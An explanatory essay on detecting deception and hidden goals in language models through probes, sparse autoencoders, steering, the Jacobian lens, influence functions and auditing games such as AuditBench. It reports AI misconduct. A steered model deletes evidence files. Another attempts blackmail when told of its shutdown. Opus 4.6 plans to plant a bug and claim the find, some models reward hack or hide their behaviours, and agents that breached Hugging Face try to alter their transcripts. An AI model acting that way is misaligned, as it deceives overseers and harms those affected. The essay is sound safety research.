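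Probes are popular partly because they take little extra computation, since the model has already computed the activations. Anthropic uses them to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user, according to Booth's TIME report *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating) and probes that detect the cheating as it happens.

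### Splitting activations into features

A probe can detect only what its builders thought to look for. To discover what else a network represents, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, which separates activations into features without labelled examples.

They developed this tool because single neurons, the units that produce the activations, seemed to respond to unrelated things. Perhaps the network stored each concept in a combination of neurons. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide for lay readers, gives the example of a network in which neurons 1 and 2 together represent "cat", 1 and 3 represent "chair", and 2 and 3 represent "bread". With enough neurons, this scheme could store millions of concepts.

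A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It converts a list of activations, x, into a far longer list, f, and then tries to rebuild x from f. For a layer with 5,000 activations, f might have 100,000 entries. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this sum as small as possible:

(squared difference between x and the rebuilt x) + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

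The entries of f cannot be negative, and λ is a number the researchers choose. The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second penalises the autoencoder for using many entries at once. The autoencoder therefore learns to describe each list of activations as a sum of a few features from a large stock, where a feature is a direction that recurs in the network's activity.

Researchers then label each feature by reading the passages in which it is strongest. The labels in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* include "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Codebreakers do something similar when they notice that a group of symbols recurs in telegrams about shipping and guess that it means "convoy".

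The labels given to features are guesses, and they are often too neat. The lay guide reports that different teams have produced different maps of the same model, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. It adds that such maps have generally done no better than simpler methods at tasks like detecting lies. Researchers have also found features in untrained networks with random weights, and the usual summary scores often fail to distinguish these from features in trained networks. A label is best treated as a hypothesis until someone has tested it.

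### Steering as an experiment

A pattern that accompanies deception may not cause it. Steering tests this by changing the pattern and leaving the prompt and the weights alone. At a chosen layer, researchers replace the activations h with

h + αv

where v is the direction they are studying and α sets the strength. A positive α strengthens the pattern and a negative one suppresses it. The later layers carry on from the altered numbers, and the researchers compare what the model does with what it did before.

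Researchers who push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction need to set the strength carefully, because too weak a push has no effect and too strong a push turns the output into nonsense. They also need to push equally hard in random directions. If those pushes change the behaviour just as much, the chosen direction has no special role in it.

No government can run an experiment like this on a rival. CIA analysts foresaw that an invasion of Yugoslavia might draw in the Western powers, and they could reasonably suspect that fear of this was holding Stalin back. To test the idea by steering, they would have had to remove that fear from his mind, change nothing else, and rerun the crisis many times. Historians instead compare Stalin's choices in other crises, but those crises differed in many ways at once.

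### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

Anthropic used steering to examine a problem with its own safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had written 100 scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, apparently without being noticed. The model took no misaligned action in any of them, but it wrote that it suspected a test more than 80% of the time. Its perfect score was therefore weak evidence of how it would behave when it didn't suspect one.

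The researchers collected 14 directions that might represent this suspicion. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, including four whose activity on tests of this sort had increased during training. The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. For example, they recorded the activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and at the end of the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional", then subtracted one from the other. They then steered the model away from each direction at every token.

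| Condition, 100 scenarios | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no steering | 0% |
| Suspicion-related directions suppressed | 0–5% for most, 8–9% at most |
| Ten random features steered at equal strength | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, no steering | about 11% |

Every suspicion-related direction made the model voice suspicion much less often. The random features caused a smaller drop and no misaligned actions, so the misbehaviour did not come simply from disturbing the network.

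In one scenario, the model works for a company that has been giving trade secrets to students. A compliance scan is coming, and a maintenance window would let the model delete the evidence without leaving a record. Normally it refuses. When the researchers suppressed an internal direction associated with testing, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal answer had not mentioned a test, so an assessor who discounted only answers in which the model said it suspected one would have counted the refusal as sound evidence of good behaviour. Anthropic regards the case as suggestive evidence that the model's unstated recognition of the test contributed to its refusal.

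Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. It does not think the model must therefore be scheming, because recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. Steering also increased misbehaviour in longer tests, in which another AI system improvised the scenario, but the model mostly went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing aims of its own. The results also varied by topic. Steering never produced a misaligned action in a set of scenarios about financial crime. It produced one or a few in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, compared with a rate of over 40% for Claude Sonnet 4 without steering.

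Some of these results may have less interesting explanations. The steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have damaged its reasoning. A direction could also represent both suspicion of a test and something closer to ethics, although the prompts that produced the contrasting pairs did not mention good or bad conduct. The figure of 8–9% is the highest of many results, so chance probably inflated it a little. In an earlier version of the model, without steering, the strength of the features only weakly predicted which of 1,000 responses would be misaligned.

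Even so, the experiment should change an assessor's estimate. A result of 0 in 100 would ordinarily suggest a true rate below about 3%. After the steering results, a rate several times higher looks possible when the model does not think it is being tested. The results do not establish that higher rate, because a steered model is not the same as an unsuspecting one. Hua has worked on a similar project that could help with this problem, using models that researchers deliberately trained to act differently during evaluations. Since the researchers know how such a model behaves outside a test, they can check whether steering brings out that behaviour.

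The problem persists in later models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion of tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that tests could largely be distinguished from real use by its internal activity. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

### Finding words the model has not written

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool that gives its results in ordinary words. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the activations at one token would alter the network's final layer at that token and later ones, then averaged the results over a thousand texts. This average is a grid of numbers, J. Multiplying a layer's activations by J, and then by the table the network uses to choose tokens, gives every word in the vocabulary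 a score. The highest-scoring words are those the model is most disposed to produce at some point, whether or not it ever does.

In one test, the prompt was about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction and changed nothing else, the model's answer went from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

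Gurnee and colleagues tested whether changing any spider-related part of the network's activity would have worked as well. They used another method to find the pattern for each intermediate concept, then split it into the part the lens could express and the remainder. The lens part was only about 10–15% of the pattern, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the remainder from acting through the lens part.

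Gurnee and colleagues compare this small, influential part of the activity to the global workspace, which in one theory of the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether a model has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, address that question in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). People outside Anthropic can try the method, which matters more for assessing intentions than whether a model has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains the lens and reproduces a small example on an open model.

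The lens can detect reasoning that a model doesn't write down. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though the model wrote only about the painting. GPT-6 Astra did the same kind of divided work when it described a desk and then answered a trivia question.

The researchers also applied the lens to a scenario in which an AI assistant reads a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and will shut it down that day. Before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "blackmail", as well as "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, it voiced suspicion of a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%,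 and attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7%. In most of the other runs, it still refused on ethical grounds.

Gurnee and colleagues take "leverage" as a sign that the model was considering coercion. It may have been, but an honest employee who read those emails would also notice that they could be used for blackmail. The word is about as likely to appear in a model that notices this opportunity and rejects it as in one that intends to use it, so on its own it is poor evidence of intention. A case involving Claude Opus 4.6 provides better evidence. After failing to find a real bug in some software, the model decided to plant one and claim to have discovered it. "Fake" appeared in the lens as the model wrote "add", before its text contained any word of that kind, and stayed there while the model wavered between the fabrication and another honest attempt.

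Two further tests used models in which researchers had implanted aims. One model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and counted how often words such as "trick" and "secretly" appeared in the lens. These words were common in the cheating model and almost absent in a comparison model. The other model secretly catered to the biases of the system that scored it. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its lens results even when it was asked to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared in its comparison model.

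The cheating model learned first from documents describing how to cheat and later by practising on coding tasks. The suspicious words were already frequent after it had trained on the documents alone, so they may partly reflect what the documents described and not only what the model was disposed to do. The researchers also knew which words to count, but an assessor facing an unknown aim would not.

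An assessor looking for concealed aims could miss some with the lens, because it captures only part of the model's activity. While the model was working on a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced Spanish with French in that part. When they asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named a French one, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Routine processing evidently bypasses the part the lens captures, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might too.

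### What an alarm is worth, and what silence is worth

Suppose a probe monitors 10,000 of a model's actions, of which 1% are deceptive. It detects 90% of the deceptive actions and gives a false alarm on 1% of the honest ones. The alarm is then triggered by 90 of the 100 deceptive actions and 99 of the 9,900 honest ones.

| Detection rate | Alarms from deception | False alarms | Chance of deception after an alarm | Chance of deception after silence |
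|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 99 | about 48% | about 0.1% |
| 20% | 20 | 99 | about 17% | about 0.8% |

With the better probe, slightly less than half of alarms are correct, even though the probe sounds very accurate. Honest actions are so much more common than deceptive ones that false alarms on a small share of them slightly outnumber correct alarms on nearly all the deceptive ones. Punishing or retraining the model after every alarm would therefore be a mistake. An alarm is still valuable because it raises the chance of deception from 1% to 48%, and the alarms narrow the developer's investigation from 10,000 actions to 189.

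If the better probe raises no alarm, the chance of deception falls to a tenth of what it was. If a probe that detects only 20% of real deception raises no alarm, the chance is still about 0.8%, close to the 1% the assessor started with. Both probes have a false-alarm rate of 1%, so a developer that measured only false alarms would not notice the difference between them.

A weak probe can still catch a model that deceives repeatedly. If a model deceived its users 20 times and the probe had an independent 20% chance of detecting each deception, it would have a 99% chance of detecting at least one. But the misses may not be independent, since all 20 deceptions come from the same weights. If the probe misses one because this model's deception looks different from the lies in the probe's training examples, it will probably miss the rest for the same reason.

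### Measuring detection without known cases

A developer can estimate the false-alarm rate by running the probe on a large amount of ordinary work and having people check the alarms. To measure the detection rate, the developer also needs to know about the deceptions the probe missed, but a successful deception is by definition one the developer doesn't know about.

Counter-intelligence services have the same problem. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow. The agency learned that the tests had failed only because it caught him by other means, and it could not count the tests that had failed to detect spies it never caught.

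AI developers can create test cases with known answers. They can instruct a model to lie, or train one to have a secret aim, as researchers did with the two models that Gurnee and colleagues examined and with the larger AuditBench collection. But these cases may be easier to detect than cases that arise naturally. When a model lies on instruction, its activations may reflect the instruction more than the lie. An aim implanted in a few days of training may leave a cruder trace in the network than one that developed gradually.

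Deceptions that a developer has caught in real use are more natural, but they include only those that could be caught. Developers can allow for this with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose a trace monitor finds 60 deceptions, a probe finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The probe found half of those on the monitor's list, so if the two methods work independently, it probably finds half of all deceptions, and there are about 100 in total. If some deceptions are hard for both methods to find, as they would be if a capable model were trying to hide, the true total is higher and the probe finds less than half.

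Researchers can also train a probe on one type of lie and test it on types absent from its training data. A sharp drop in detection would suggest that the probe might miss real deception, which is also absent from that data. A small drop would be encouraging, but no test of this kind can establish whether the probe would detect real deception.

### Whether deception is anywhere in particular

Probes and features depend on a match between a human concept and a pattern in the network. Some concepts match well. For example, researchers have found a direction in several models that reliably makes them refuse a request. Saying that one of these models "has decided to refuse" then means much the same as saying that its activation along that direction is high.

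Strategic deception may not correspond to any single pattern in a network. It involves some idea of what another party believes, a prediction of how that party will react, and behaviour that would change if either were different. A model that has learned always to call the sky green is wrong but not deceptive in this sense. Several parts of the network might contribute to deception, differently on each occasion. Similarly, a chess program can favour one move over another because of a search through thousands of positions, and no single line of its code or number in its memory contains the reason. Looking for a deception neuron could be the same mistake as that of a visitor described by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who sees all the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks where the university is.

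This is a good reason not to expect a perfect deception detector, even after a great deal of progress in interpretability, but it is a weaker argument against partial ones. Researchers can look for the ingredients of deception separately, and they have already found and suppressed one that a patient deceiver would need, the recognition of tests. A detector can also work without locating the intention itself if it picks up something that is much more common when the intention is present, as a smoke alarm detects fires by their smoke.

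Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has argued that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI but is still useful. He doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture of a network. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* includes his example of a neuron that responds to pointed objects but might play a part in a plan to take over the world when active together with one for socks. An assessor who has explained most of a network still cannot show that the rest contains nothing dangerous.

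Nanda, quoted by Henry, argues that interpretability can be "a layer in a defence-in-depth strategy". It helps as long as it has some signal and does not fail in the same cases as the other layers. If a trace monitor misses 40% of deceptions and a probe misses 50%, together they miss only 20% when their failures are independent. If the probe misses everything the monitor misses, it adds nothing and together they still miss 40%.

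There is some reason to hope that examining a model's internal activity would fail in different ways from reading what it writes, because a model can edit its writing more easily than its computation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had searched for ways to alter those transcripts, and METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's report or in OpenAI's. By the time of the investigation, even OpenAI's researchers no longer had access to the model.

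It is unclear how much more they would have learned from the activations. The attack on Hugging Face was a long and complicated task, and Henry also quotes Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models working on such tasks.

### Training against a probe

If a probe can detect cheating, a developer will be tempted to penalise the model whenever it triggers the probe. Many researchers consider this dangerous for the same reason they avoid penalising reasoning traces. The model may keep cheating but represent it in a way the probe does not recognise, so the lack of a detection would be much weaker evidence that the model is not cheating. According to Henry, one group of researchers reduced a probe's detection rate to zero when they had access to the probe or controlled the model's training.

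Goodfire announced on 5 November 2026 that it had trained models against a probe with good results. In the experiment, as Booth describes it, the researchers set several models maths puzzles and gave them a file of answers that they were not to open. Ordinary training, which rewarded only correct answers, taught the models to look almost every time. When training also penalised them for triggering a reward-hacking probe, the rate fell to nearly zero. The researchers then gave the models chess problems. The model trained without the penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the model that had been penalised on the maths puzzles alone.

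The researchers could see directly whether a model had opened the file, so they did not have to rely on the probe to measure cheating. The results are good evidence that cheating declined rather than becoming harder to detect. But developers most need a probe when they cannot see the cheating directly, and in those cases they could not check the results this way. The models were also about 1/300th the size of the leading systems. Thomas Fel, one of the researchers, expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the method work better, but nobody has yet shown that it works better on larger models.

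Goodfire's researchers accept that the penalty can change the pattern the probe detects. Fel says that refitting the probe could recover the pattern in their experiments, and that more sophisticated statistical tools could find combinations that simple probes missed. But to refit a probe, researchers need new examples of cheating that they have identified in some other way. A developer that trains against one probe would be wise to keep others out of training and use them only for checking. These would be safer to rely on than the probe used in training, although the training might also disturb the patterns they detect.

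### Whether most neurons already make sense

Three weeks earlier, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire had published an essay, "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", which challenges the belief that neurons often combine unrelated concepts. He had helped to establish that belief, which led researchers to build sparse autoencoders. One of its best-known illustrations was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks that it responds to a V-shaped outline that the two share. He believes that neurons rarely combine unrelated concepts, and that they instead start with one concept and extend to related ones, as when a neuron for the letters "iy" comes to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself".

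Cammarata examined the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, and counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, calling these its "poles". In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes him as saying that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

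In 2023, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. As thezvi points out, this doesn't mean that progress went from 1.7% to 90%, because the two figures come from different models and use different standards. Hindustan Times gives a closer comparison, reporting that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The margin of error for a sample that size is about four percentage points. Deciding whether a neuron has "one main meaning" is less certain, because a reader who is determined to find a common theme in its examples often can. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda thinks that the essay's definition is too loose and that several of its examples still look like mixtures. He called the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall outlook.

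Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and its figures as preliminary. The one map he shows of a trillion-parameter model covers a part he chose by hand, and Goodfire has not begun full audits at that scale. A technical paper is supposed to follow. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the subject. It rents its interpretability tools to other AI companies, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the company has held talks with OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership.

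If the essay is right, the developer is like a codebreaker who has worked out most of a rival's vocabulary, which is much better than having only the intercepted telegrams. Researchers could check a probe more easily by seeing which neurons it relied on and whether those neurons had anything to do with deception. Nanda's worry about combinations would remain, and in a model with a million neurons, the unexplained 2% would still be 20,000 neurons.

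Cammarata thinks deception is made of smaller parts rather than located in one place, and that researchers will recognise those parts only once they have looked at the mechanisms. He also thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than picking out the parts researchers care about most, because each neuron they explain narrows the possible explanations of its neighbours. If he is right, a dependable detector for deception would come after researchers had mapped most of the network.

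## Tracing a model's training and auditing it for hidden goals

Researchers are still mapping what happens inside networks, but a developer can also search the training data for the texts and tasks that taught a model to behave as it does. The developer chose that data and usually still has it.

### What the training record can show

A political leader's aims have causes too, but nobody has a full record of them. A biographer may suspect that years in the revolutionary underground taught Stalin to expect betrayal, but can't list everything he read and heard before 1939, or rerun his life without those years to see whether he would still have signed the pact with Hitler. A developer has a full record of what its model was trained on and, if the model is small, can afford to retrain it without some of that data to see whether its behavior changes.

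Companies often keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its OLMo models. One of these models learned from 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, far more than anyone could read. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in its training data.

The tool uses an index of every position in the data, sorted by the text that follows it. For each position in the answer, it looks up the words that come next in this index. The neighbouring entries show the longest passage starting at that position that also appears in the data. The tool keeps the longest and least common passages and retrieves up to ten documents for each. The whole process takes about four and a half seconds for a typical answer.

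Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the answer. The model might have written the same sentence without it, and a document can shape an answer without sharing a phrase with it. Exact matching is also easy to disrupt. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a long piece of code breaks the match into short fragments that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranks first.

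The tool is even less useful for explaining a model's judgements. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied it to an OLMo model's answers to moral questions and found 86% of the matching text in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision itself. A decision may be only a few words long, which would account for some of the difference. Even so, finding the source of a model's phrases does not show why it decided as it did.

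Researchers can address cause more directly with influence functions, which they use to estimate how an answer would have changed if the developer had left a particular document out of training. Retraining a large model once for every document would take far too much computation, so they work from the finished model. For any text, they can calculate which small changes to the weights would make that text more probable.

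Suppose a network had only two weights, and a suspicious answer would become more probable if the first rose by 2 and the second fell by 1. These changes form the list (2, −1). The corresponding list is (1, −1) for document A and (−1, −2) for document B. Multiplying each document's entries by the matching entries in the answer's list and adding the results gives 3 for A and 0 for B. By this estimate, training on A made the suspicious answer more probable and training on B had no effect.

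The full formula includes a correction:

influence of document z on answer a = gₐᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

Here gₐ and g_z are the lists for the answer and the document, and H describes how sharply the model's total training error curves as its weights change. If changing a weight would sharply raise the error on the rest of the data, one document's effect on that weight counts for less. H has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers can only approximate it for a large model. The formula also assumes that training has reduced the error as far as possible, but developers rarely train language models for that long.

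Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked whether influence functions find the right training data. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern. They tested on sentences that only the first version of a model handled correctly, since that version had probably learned the pattern from the sentences they later removed. Influence functions should have ranked the removed sentences near the top.

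They often did, but the success rate varied widely. With the largest model, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the right pattern in tests of phrases like "there are few cars". The best result was 30% for words like "himself", where an ordinary keyword search scored 100%, and 35% for facts, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital.

Many of the other top-ranked sentences were only loosely relevant. In the experiment on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for a fact linking two names contained only one of the names, and 19% contained both. Removing every sentence with both names, and many with just one, lowered the model's score only from 20.5% to 17.3%. An assessor looking for the documents that led a model to mislead its users might similarly find that few of them mention misleading anyone.

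Methods of tracing influence can also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one kind of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim. A developer accused of using bad data would have an obvious reason to do so.

### Why the same data can produce different goals

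Even a perfect account of which data shaped a model would not show what goal it had learned. Suppose every coding task in training came with tests that only correct code could pass. A model that aims to write correct code and one that aims to pass the tests would earn the same scores on every task, so the training record could not distinguish them. The models would behave differently only on a faulty test. States face the same problem in Rosato's account, since a state that wants safety and one that wants to dominate may both build a large army.

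Training a model on a narrow subject can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several finished models, training them further on a small set of examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models.

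Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Neither dataset produced the effect. An assessor who inspected only the code would have thought the two insecure datasets equally dangerous. The effect seems to have depended on whether the assistant writing the code appeared to be helping a teacher or quietly harming a customer.

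One explanation is that a model has learned from earlier training how different characters behave, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on harmful code may strengthen a malicious character in general because that is an easy way to make the code more probable. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found some support for the idea that earlier training matters. A model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned its answers would be afterwards.

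A conventional safety test that consists only of direct requests for harmful help could miss emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an affected model may still refuse such requests while giving misaligned answers to broader, open-ended questions.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used influence functions to find which training examples were responsible for misaligned answers. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and asked it 44 questions, ten times each. Another model scored the answers and classed about 45% as misaligned. The researchers then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model, repeating each version of the experiment 12 times.

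Removing a random fifth barely changed the rate. Removing the fifth that the method rated most influential lowered it to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. When the researchers used only a twentieth of the data, the rate was as high as 60% or as low as 20%, depending on which examples they chose.

All the examples were bad advice, and a standard filter for harmful text flagged every one. The filter's finer scores predicted some of the differences, but influence functions generally did better. The influence functions' predictions worked best for the model used to produce them, since the most influential examples differed between models. An assessor therefore cannot rate a dataset once and apply the result to every model trained on it. The modest fall from 45% to 40% suggests that no small group of examples was responsible.

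Models can also develop broader misalignment from learning to cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that misalignment rose clearly as models learned to reward hack, but not in models that never learned to. When models were told during training that the hacks were acceptable, they stayed about as aligned as models that had never hacked. The researchers also tried to teach this view through invented documents. The resulting model said, even under hostile questioning, that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour. But the documents did not prevent the wider misalignment, so the model's consistently stated belief did not control what it learned from cheating.

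Apparent remedies for emergent misalignment also need to be checked in different settings. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide the misalignment until a trigger appears in the context.

### Traits passed on through numbers

An assessor cannot always spot dangerous data by reading it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described one such case, which they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats, had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the remaining numbers. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes named the cat.

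The instruction about cats slightly changed which digits the teacher chose, so the numbers carried traces of its preference. Training the student to imitate those digits changed its weights in a way that also made it more likely to name cats. Other researchers found that the effect vanished when they excluded the points in the sequences where the teacher and student would have chosen different tokens.

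Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Its rank determines how many weights are added. Nief and colleagues trained student models on 10,000 examples per dataset and found that the effect was usually strongest at an intermediate rank. It disappeared when they trained all the weights.

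The student also had to be given similar prompts in training and testing. In one experiment, a Qwen model originally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After fine-tuning with Qwen's standard opening instruction, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when that instruction was present, but only 12.9% when the researchers left it out.

This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but the trait can still be hard to detect. An auditor who left out the opening instruction would have found a nearly normal model. It is also unclear how widely the explanation applies. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, which they trained through the company's service. OpenAI does not publish how that service fine-tunes models, so Nief and colleagues had to study open-weight models instead.

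### Audits where the answer is known

If developers cannot tell from the training data what goal a model has, they have to examine the model itself. Researchers can test how well these alignment audits work by giving a model a hidden goal and asking people who don't know the goal to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic first trained a model on documents describing flaws in the systems that score answers during training. Then they trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model went on to exploit others that it had only read about, which is evidence that it had a general goal of pleasing the scorer and not just a collection of habits. The researchers also trained it to conceal this goal.

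Four teams looked for the goal, and three found it. Those three had access to the weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies. Four teams are too few to establish how much access matters, but a later auditing game had a similar result. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompting alone was not enough in that game to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

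Human auditors are scarce, and they cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

The researchers trained each behaviour into the models using either conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. The models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. One method used examples of evasive answers, and a tougher one also penalised confessions.

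The investigating agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
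| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools change how the agent prompts the model. In text completion, the model continues raw text without the usual chat format. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. A helper model supplies a wide variety of prompts, and without them none of the three tools beat ordinary chat.

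Sometimes these tools worked by recovering part of the training record. When the agent made one model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. So the agent compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism. With this tool and its helper, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools that examined the model's internal activity helped.

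Internal tools were useful in some other cases. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in only one of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded eight times, because features related to regulation and criticism of government helped it decide what to ask about. But two of the prompting tools did even better, succeeding 15 times each.

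### Evidence the agent did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent reach the right conclusion. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. The gap arose partly because the agent underused its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never used it.

The agent could also rely too much on a tool. When it had Petri's transcripts, it questioned the model about a third as often and missed behaviours it normally found through chat. Steering towards honesty caused worse confusion, because the steered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour. Such a confession is weak evidence, like one an interrogator extracts by force.

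In other runs the agent had the right clue but didn't understand what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. The officials Yarhi-Milo studied also overlooked evidence that others thought decisive, but the agent, unlike them, had no career or ideology to protect. More capable agents may be better at recognising what such clues mean.

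The way a model was trained mattered as much as the tools. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the simpler training against confession, but in only 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the tougher training. With these tougher models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

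How much a clean audit should reassure a developer depends heavily on these rates. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that a model without one always passes. The best tool found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group of models. If an audit with that success rate found nothing, the chance of a hidden goal would fall to about 3%. With a success rate of 22.2%, it would fall only to about 16%. A developer auditing a new model does not know which of these rates is closer to the audit's success rate on that model.

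The assumption that a benign model always passes is also optimistic. A real auditor has to be able to conclude that a model is probably fine, but every AuditBench model had something planted in it, and the agent had to make ten guesses each time. The benchmark therefore does not measure how often an audit would report a hidden goal where none exists.

### Planted goals and natural ones

Sheshadri and colleagues share the worry that planted aims are easier to find than natural ones, because narrow fine-tuning changes only a small part of a network, and one that is fairly easy to interpret. Most of the behaviours in AuditBench are also quirks simple enough to describe in a sentence, while a natural aim might be vaguer or appear only in some contexts.

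Emergent misalignment is somewhat closer to the natural case. Researchers did not choose the wider misbehaviour, but they did choose the bad advice or insecure code that led to it, and they knew that data was harmful. A better test would use a model that had misbehaved without anyone intending it, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face provided one. OpenAI told investigators that the main model involved was a research model. As far as they could tell, nobody had built it to demonstrate dangerous tendencies.

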